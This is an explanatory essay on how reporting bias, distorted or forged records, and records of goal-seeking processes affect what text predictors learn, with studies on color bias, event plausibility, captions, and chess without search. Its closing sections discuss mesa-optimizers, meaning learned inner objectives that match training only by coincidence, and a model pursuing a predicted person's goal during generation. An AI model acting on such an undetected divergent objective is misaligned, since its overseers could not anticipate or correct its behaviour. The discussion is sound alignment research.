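The largest models' answers matched people's ratings more closely than they matched the word counts. Five examples can't have taught PaLM the colors of nearly 200 objects, so it must have learned many of them beforehand. The examples may have made it clearer that the question was about objects, not phrases.

These results are consistent with the formula because the selection function depends on context. People rarely write "Most bananas are yellow", but when a sentence begins "Most bananas are", "yellow" is a likely continuation. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned what words like "most" imply. They also caution that the large models may have memorized longer passages that mention the typical color, and that counts of two- and three-word phrases would miss those passages.

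Newer models still show color bias. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) found that imbalances in training frequency made a color bias more likely in four open models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3. But the imbalances predicted individual cases weakly, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

### Impossible events and unlikely ones

The product P(e)s(e) is zero for an impossible event, however newsworthy it would be, but an unlikely event can appear in text almost as often as a likely one. Suppose nannies tutor boys 100 times as often as boys tutor nannies, but people are 50 times as likely to write about a boy who tutors his nanny. The ordinary event will then appear in text only twice as often as the unusual one. A text predictor should therefore distinguish possible events from impossible ones more easily than likely events from unlikely ones.

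Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, found that five models distinguished possible from impossible events more reliably than likely from unlikely ones. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to pairs of sentences with the roles reversed. For pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the models gave the higher probability to the possible event in 93% to 98% of cases. For pairs like "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they gave the higher probability to the likelier event in only 74% to 84%. People's average ratings were right for 100% of the first kind of pair and 95% of the second. The gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear.

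Kauf and colleagues offer reporting bias as one explanation. Another is that "laptop" can't be the subject of "bought" in ordinary English, so a model could reject the impossible sentence using learned patterns of which nouns go with which verbs, without any information about how often events happen.

In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found that models can give even impossible events a higher probability than possible ones. Under some conditions, every model they tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance at ranking the possible event higher. For example, the models rated "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" as more probable than "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer". Nobody reports brakes giving out parking tickets, so the selection function can't be the reason. The association between cars and brakes probably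 caused the error.

### Changing what people write down

One can isolate the selection function by keeping the events the same and changing only what people are asked to report. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the original instructions from COCO, a standard image collection, 2% of captions mentioned something absent from the picture and 2% mentioned what came before or after the scene. When the instructions asked for these details, the shares rose to 52% and 44%.

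COCO's original instructions told people not to describe the past or future, so part of the second increase came from removing that rule. But under two other sets of instructions, which asked for object counts and positions instead, 0% and 1% of captions described the past or future. Captions written by a language model also left out much of this information.

Kamath's team connect these omissions to weaknesses in vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. They estimate that only 0.1% of the two billion captions in LAION, a collection from the web, describe where objects are relative to each other. OpenCLIP models, trained on LAION, did little better than chance at choosing between "left of", "right of", "on" and "under". Scaling up did not fix this across the 32 combinations of model and training size that the team compared.

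Scale helped with colors in Liu's study, so the two results seem to conflict. One difference is that text contains general statements about the colors of objects, while no general statement reveals whether the cup is left of the plate in a particular photograph. OpenCLIP also learns to match images with captions rather than to predict the next token, so its results may not carry over to language models.

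Models with undisclosed training data did much better. OpenAI's o1 was right 97.6% of the time on positions and 97% on before and after, but only 64.7% on absent properties, where guessing would give 25%. This comparison includes no models newer than 2024, so it is a poor guide to the best models of 2026.

More complete captions could in principle fix the problem, but there is little evidence that they do. After further training on data in which 39% of the examples involved counting, an older model counted correctly for 54.4% of images, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The test had only 507 images, so chance could explain much of the difference.

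### Errors and inventions inside a record

Some distortions change a record's content without affecting whether anyone writes it down. People who read a scale by eye often favor certain final digits, especially 0 and 5. Suppose the observer who keeps the temperature log writes 0 as the tenths digit 40% of the time, 5 another 20%, and each other digit 5%. A predictor that has learned this habit needs 2.7 bits for that digit instead of 3.3. This reduction of 0.6 bits is about a quarter of the reduction a good weather forecast gives for the same reading, and the habit is much easier to learn than the weather.

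When an instrument fails, predicting its log can require a model of the instrument instead of the weather. If the thermometer sticks at 14.2 °C, a predictor that keeps forecasting the weather will still need about 5.4 bits to encode each daily reading, while one that gives the repeated value a probability of 99% will need only about 0.01 bits. A few identical readings might also mean steady weather, and a log from a nearby station would help to tell the difference.

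Researchers can distort a result by trying several analyses and reporting whichever comes out positive. Suppose this raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 20% in the publication example. The 10,000 studies then produce 800 true positives and 1,800 false ones, so the share of positive results that come from true hypotheses falls from 64% to 31%. Selective publication left that share unchanged. A model trained on the resulting papers would overestimate how often positive results happen and, unless it had other evidence, how often they are true.

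Invented data reflect the habits of the person who made them up. Suppose that people who invent coin tosses switch between heads and tails 60% of the time, because long runs look suspicious to them. A predictor that recognizes the forgery can lower its average log loss by 0.03 bits per toss, while no such reduction is possible on a genuine log of a fair coin. Over 100 forged tosses, the difference is about 3 bits, which typically means the sequence is about 7 times as likely to come from a forger as from a fair coin. If 5% of such logs were forged, the predictor should then put the chance of forgery at about 28%. Training on log loss therefore rewards a model somewhat for learning which records are fake, though there is usually not enough evidence to be sure.

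### Whether the selection function is knowledge of the world

Arguably, reporting bias is a lesser problem than it seems, because what people write down is also a fact about the world. Predicting which events a newspaper will cover requires knowledge of what its readers notice, fear and value. Gordon and Van Durme point out that this knowledge can be more useful than real-world frequencies. If we hear that John is a person, inferring that he probably has a job is more helpful than inferring that he has skin cells.

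But this is mostly knowledge of writers and readers, and it can't replace knowledge of the events. Someone choosing between a motorcycle and an airplane needs to know how often each one crashes. A model that has learned only the product P(e)s(e) could give them dangerous advice.

A model with limited capacity may have a reason to learn the two factors separately, because doing so could save space. Suppose text covers 1,000 kinds of event in 50 genres, each with its own selection function. Storing the product for every combination takes 50,000 numbers. Storing how often each event happens, plus 10 numbers per genre that describe what its writers care about, takes 1,500. This saving is possible only if people's interests are simple enough to describe with so few numbers.

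Even so, a model could misjudge how often an event happens and how often people write it down. If every genre leaves out breathing, a model can explain the text equally well by treating breathing as rare or as common but too boring to mention. A complete register would remove this ambiguity, but registers cover matches, trades and server requests much better than breathing, hugging or arriving on time. For everyday events like these, a model has to rely on indirect clues, such as what people presuppose.

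A simple test would have a model predict the same kind of result under two headings, "All registered studies" and "Studies published in journals". In the publication example, the right answers are 12.5% and 39%. A model that predicted 39% under both headings would have learned only what journals print. Getting both right would be more impressive if the training text contained no register for that kind of study, because the model would have had to work out what the journals left out.

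## Records of goal-seeking processes and records of inert ones

A chess scoresheet records moves that the players chose in order to win, whereas a tide log records a process with no goal. To predict the scoresheet well, a model might have to work out which moves help a player win. Training on many records like this could produce a model that is good at finding ways to reach goals, and perhaps even one with a goal of its own.

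### A wall in the way

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, even when something disturbs it along the way. One example is a program that computes the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still arrives at about 1.414. A satellite doesn't qualify, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. An inert process like this follows its dynamics without steering toward any particular state.

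Blocking something's path with a wall is a simple test of whether it is seeking a goal. A ball rolling down a slope hits the wall and stays there, while a hungry rat on its way to food runs along the wall until it finds a way around.

The wall also affects the two records differently. Suppose a slope has 64 marks, and each day someone puts a wall at one of them at random. Predicting where the ball stops takes 6 bits per day if the log omits the wall's position and 0 bits if it includes it. Suppose the rat lives on a floor of 64 squares, reaches the food on 90% of days wherever the wall is, and is equally likely to end up on any other square on the remaining days. Predicting its final position takes about 1.1 bits per day, and knowing where the wall is doesn't help. Predicting its route, though, requires the wall's position and a way to work out the detour.

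The line between goal-seeking and inert processes isn't sharp. Flint counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. A barrier would stop the ball, but a robot with the goal of getting it to the bottom could lift it over. Flint treats this as a difference of degree, because the robot can overcome more kinds of disturbance than gravity can.

The robot is also easier to redirect. A tiny change to its program could make it push the ball to the top instead, but no change that small would make a ball roll uphill by itself. So one sentence about a robot's or a person's goal can change a text predictor's best prediction for everything that follows.

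### Predicting from goals and predicting from physics

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict the moves of a chess computer. From the physical stance, one traces the energy through its circuits. From the design stance, one follows the instructions in its program. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the computer has goals and information, and works out the most rational move.

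Dennett wrote that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent's best hope was the intentional stance, which here means working out the best move and expecting the computer to make it. This can fail if the computer is the better player. In other cases the method takes almost no work. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict that it will go toward the cheese.

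We can also describe a lectern as wanting to stay where it is, but we can predict its behavior at least as well using physics. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains that Dennett therefore attributes beliefs and desires only to systems whose behavior we can't reliably predict without doing so. Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with the objection that whether people have beliefs would then depend on who is predicting them, since a sufficiently clever physicist wouldn't need the intentional stance for people either.

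Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces Dennett's reply. He imagines Martians who can calculate the motion of every particle on Wall Street and so predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance. When a broker orders 500 General Motors shares, they predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But they miss a real pattern if they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

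Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between an ordinary listener and a Martian. A woman answers the phone, repeats that the caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The listener predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction, but only by calculating a vast number of physical events, including how the driver brakes to avoid a collision.

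Log loss depends only on how accurate the predictor's probabilities are, whether or not it sees the pattern. But the Martian, who predicts from physics, needs to know the positions of the particles, and the text of the call contains only a few sentences. Physics is no help with so little information, while the caller's plans provide most of what anyone could know about the next hour. Goals are useful to a text predictor because text leaves out the physical details, which no real model could process anyway.

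### Agent or device

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed a way to calculate which stance to take. They moved a triangle around a small maze containing four colored balloons, then calculated whether its path looked more like an agent's or a device's.

A device, in their program, chooses each step from its last step and whatever is directly in front of it. With four possible steps and six kinds of square, that makes 24 situations, each with its own response. An agent has one of the balloons as its goal and usually takes a step along a shortest route to it. The program doesn't know which balloon the agent wants, which rule the device follows, or how often either makes mistakes, so it averages over the possibilities. If M is the probability that each kind of system gives to the observed path, and the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, then

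P(agent | path) = M(agent) / [M(agent) + M(device)]

If a 25-step path always follows the single best route to one balloon, the agent description encodes it in at most 6.7 bits, 2 to identify the balloon and 4.7 because the error rate is unknown. Encoding each step as a random guess would take 50 bits.

Converted from nats to bits, the losses on six of the paths were:

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
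|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Turning at each wall | 29 | 66 |
| Straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 93 | 44 |
| 100 random steps | 204 | 208 |

The 10-bit difference for the straight path makes an agent over 900 times as likely as a device. For the triangle that turned at each wall, a simple reflex predicts the path much better than a desire to avoid walls does. For the path with a change of target, the researchers used a version of the agent that occasionally switches goals. Without goal switching, the agent's loss was 133 bits, so the device description would have predicted the path better. A predictor that uses goals must also account for how long people tend to stick to them.

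The difference between the columns also measures how much modeling the goal would help in predicting a record of the path. The benefit can be small. With 1,000 possible targets instead of four, identifying the right one would take up to 8 more bits, leaving an advantage of only about 2 bits on the straight path. A longer path would make up for those extra bits, because a predictor has to identify the goal only once.

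These losses don't measure how much computation the predictions require. The program had to solve the maze for each balloon before it could calculate the agent's probabilities. A neural network that predicted the triangle's path from its goal would have to do a similar computation or find a substitute for it.

The method also does not show what goes on inside the triangle. A system can look like an agent from the outside without doing any search. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which suggests moves and can play at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, so the simplest way to predict its moves is to assume that it wants to win.

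### From goals in the data to search in the model

Together, these ideas suggest an argument about how records of goal-seeking affect the models that train on them:

1. The most compact way to predict a goal-seeking process uses its goal and its options.
2. To use them, a predictor has to work out which option serves the goal.
3. Working that out is search.
4. Such records therefore favor search inside the predictor.

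*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons to take this argument seriously. First, people often act as optimizers, so a system that can reason about people can probably reason about optimization, and it might reuse the same machinery to optimize. Second, search is compact. A general method for solving mazes takes fewer bits to store than a list of every turn in a long maze, and it also works on other mazes.

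They illustrate the value of search with a toy model, in which one bit of optimization halves the number of candidates. Training can supply P bits in total and has to prepare a system for N different situations. If the system also does x bits of search in each situation, and training spends f(x) bits to make that search possible, then each situation gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x bits

Suppose P is 1,000,000 and f(x) is 1,000x². With 1,000 situations, the best value of x is 0.5, and almost all of the roughly 1,000 bits per situation come from preparation. With 60,000 situations, the best value is 30, and preparation adds less than 2 bits per situation. So search is worth more when the task is more varied. But in this model, every situation needs a completely different response. If a lesson from one chess position also applies to thousands of others, preparation contributes much more.

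Even if the argument is right, "search inside the predictor" could mean three things. A model might only represent an optimizer, for example by encoding that White wants to win, much as Othello-GPT encodes the colors of the discs. It might also run a search as a subroutine, looking a few moves ahead to see what White could play. Or it might be an inner optimizer, which selects its own outputs by searching for those that serve an objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this a mesa-optimizer, and they stress that the network as a whole runs the search, not a separate agent inside it.

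Suppose a weak chess player finds the strongest move 30% of the time, and a model has to predict the player's next move. A model that represents the player's aim and rating could estimate that percentage from similar positions. One with a search subroutine could find the strongest move, then give it a probability of 30%. But an inner optimizer that chose its outputs to win at chess might give that move 90%. Its average loss on such moves would be 1.5 bits higher than if it gave 30%, so training would push against this goal.

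### Chess, prices, scores and tides

Chess is a good example because its rules are fixed and its goal is clear. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so guessing at random takes 4.9 bits. If a player chooses the strongest move 60% of the time and the others equally often, a predictor that can identify the strongest move needs only 2.9 bits on average. The next position is usually new, so a model can't find the strongest move from memory alone. The exception is the opening, where players repeat moves so often that a model can predict them from frequency.

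Share prices don't fit well among records of goal-seeking processes, even though every trader has a goal. A broker's order for 500 shares is easy to predict from the client's instructions. But competing traders have already acted on most of what they can predict about the price, so modeling their goals does little to help predict how it will change next.

A market can still pass a version of the wall test. Suppose a clerk sells a million shares by mistake and the price drops 5%. Other traders will probably buy the shares and push the price back up, so information about the mistake makes a rebound predictable. On an ordinary day, traders have no such mistake to correct, and the value they are aiming at changes with the news.

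In football, the two teams work against each other, and chance decides many of the goals. A Poisson model predicts the scores fairly well from average scoring rates, without any information about what either team is trying to do. The aims matter more when they change. Suppose a draw would send both Rovers and Town through to the next round, and teams in that position draw 60% of the time instead of the usual 26%. A predictor that used this fact would save about 0.37 bits on the result. It would need to understand the tournament rules, but do hardly any search.

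A predictor of tides needs only the phases of a few regular cycles, because the sea doesn't choose between options. But predicting some records of inert processes does require search. Suppose a report lists when an earthquake's waves reached several stations. To predict the last arrival time from the others, a predictor has to estimate where the earthquake began. Seismologists often do this by trying a location, comparing the arrival times it implies with the observed ones, and adjusting the location until they fit.

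This is a search over causes instead of actions, but it needs similar machinery to generate candidates, score them and keep the best. The same is true of the Rule 30 experiment by Finzi and colleagues, in which a model had to infer hidden bits from a completely mechanical process. Records of inert processes could therefore favor search in a predictor too, and some records of goal-seeking, such as the football scores, hardly favor it.

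### Strong chess without explicit search

Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2019 that a network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which follows the branches of possible moves and replies. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a network can play without built-in search.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" trained transformers to predict the chess engine Stockfish 16's evaluations of moves. The positions came from 10 million games on the chess website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the program computes the network's estimate for each legal move and plays the move with the highest one, without generating any of the positions that might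 follow.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. The researchers compared it with other systems on games against bots and on 10,000 puzzles, each of which required the whole correct sequence of moves:

| System | Learned from | Search during play | Rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | General text, then instructions | No | 1755 | 66.5% |
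| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | Stockfish's estimates | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | Games against itself | No | 2318 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Games against itself | Yes | 2620 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | An earlier Stockfish's estimates | Yes | 2713 | 99.8% |

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network can't have memorized most of the answers and must have learned patterns that carry over to new positions. This counts against the premise that working out the best option requires search, at least the kind Stockfish does.

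Search still helps, though. By the usual rating formula, Stockfish's lead of 414 points means it would score about 92% against the network. Adding search to Leela's network raised its rating by 302 points. Shortcuts can replace a lot of search, but these results suggest that a predictor would still benefit from doing some.

The network's rating against humans may also overstate its strength. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people tend to resign lost games while bots play on, that bots may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

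The network can fail to finish a game it is winning, because its input is only the current position and it may switch between plans when several moves all look certain to win. In one example, it could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a move that led to checkmate in five. To prevent this, the researchers had the program consult Stockfish when the top five moves all had estimated chances of winning above 99%, so the published ratings include a little help from search in positions that were already won.

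The network might also search internally without being programmed to. A transformer processes its input in a series of layers, and Ruoss and colleagues suggest that deeper networks could run more steps of an iterative computation such as search. They compared small networks with different depths but the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 55% with 2 layers, 41% with 4, 80% with 8, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. Depth clearly helps, but this is weak evidence of search because depth helps with many kinds of computation.

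Any internal search would have to be very selective. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 810,000 possible lines four turns deep, far too many for a 16-layer network to follow one after another. To test whether the network looks ahead at all, researchers could check whether it represents possible later moves. They could then alter those representations and see whether it chooses a different current move, as others did with Othello-GPT's representations of the discs.

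These results are also only indirect evidence about records. The positions came from human games, but the network learned to predict Stockfish's estimates, not the moves people played or who won. Those estimates are computed values, like the hashes in Yudkowsky's essay. Leela learned from games against itself, which aren't records that anyone wrote down either. The Maia programs are a closer match, since they learned to predict people's moves from 12 million human games.

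A game record also contains less information about each position than the training data did, because it gives the chosen move but not the quality of the 29 or so alternatives. Small networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's estimates for every move solved 83.3% of puzzles, while those trained only on its preferred move solved 65.7%. The estimates provided about 29 times as many examples, and further tests suggested that this explained most of the difference. A model would therefore need many more games to learn as much from ordinary game records.

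GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct learned chess from general text and reached a rating of 1755, a respectable level for a model that nobody designed to play the game. Its training text presumably included many game records, but it also included books and articles that explain chess. The rating doesn't show whether the model looks ahead, and it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

### Shortcuts, and searches without a goal of their own

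A language model has a fixed amount of computation for each token, which favors shortcuts over search. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that penalizing a system's computing time would have this effect, because training can work out useful rules in advance. They also predicted that the ability to save and recall intermediate results would favor search. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering has this ability, so it may have more use for search than one that has to answer immediately. Search may add nothing in simple tasks such as tic-tac-toe, which has simple rules for perfect play.

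If a predictor learns to search, the goal of the search can come from the text. In one variant of chess, players win by losing all their pieces. If the heading of a game record names that variant, a model could use the same look-ahead it uses for normal chess to find moves that give pieces away, then go back to normal chess in the next document. The goal belongs to the players the model is predicting, so prediction doesn't require the model to keep it after the game ends.

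Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Their definition of an inner optimizer also isn't limited to systems with dangerous goals. A model that compared several candidate predictions and selected the most accurate would count, with accurate prediction as its objective.

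The harder case is an objective that only happens to agree with accurate prediction on the training text. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to go to doors or to red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. Similarly, nobody can tell from low loss on chess records which objective a model would follow in situations the records don't cover.

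Pretraining doesn't reward a model for steering events. The training program supplies the next piece of real text whatever the model predicted, so the model can't make its later predictions easier by changing what happens. When predicting a chess record, a model can lower its loss by searching for the winning move, but not by trying to influence the game, which is already over. Training therefore wouldn't reward a goal beyond prediction, though it might not remove one that didn't worsen the score.

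When someone uses a language model to generate text, its predictions become part of the text it continues, and if they are chess moves, an opponent has to answer them. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct won games this way, whether or not it had any goal of its own. Similarly, a model that accurately predicts a determined person's next steps can end up pursuing that person's goal if a program carries out the steps.
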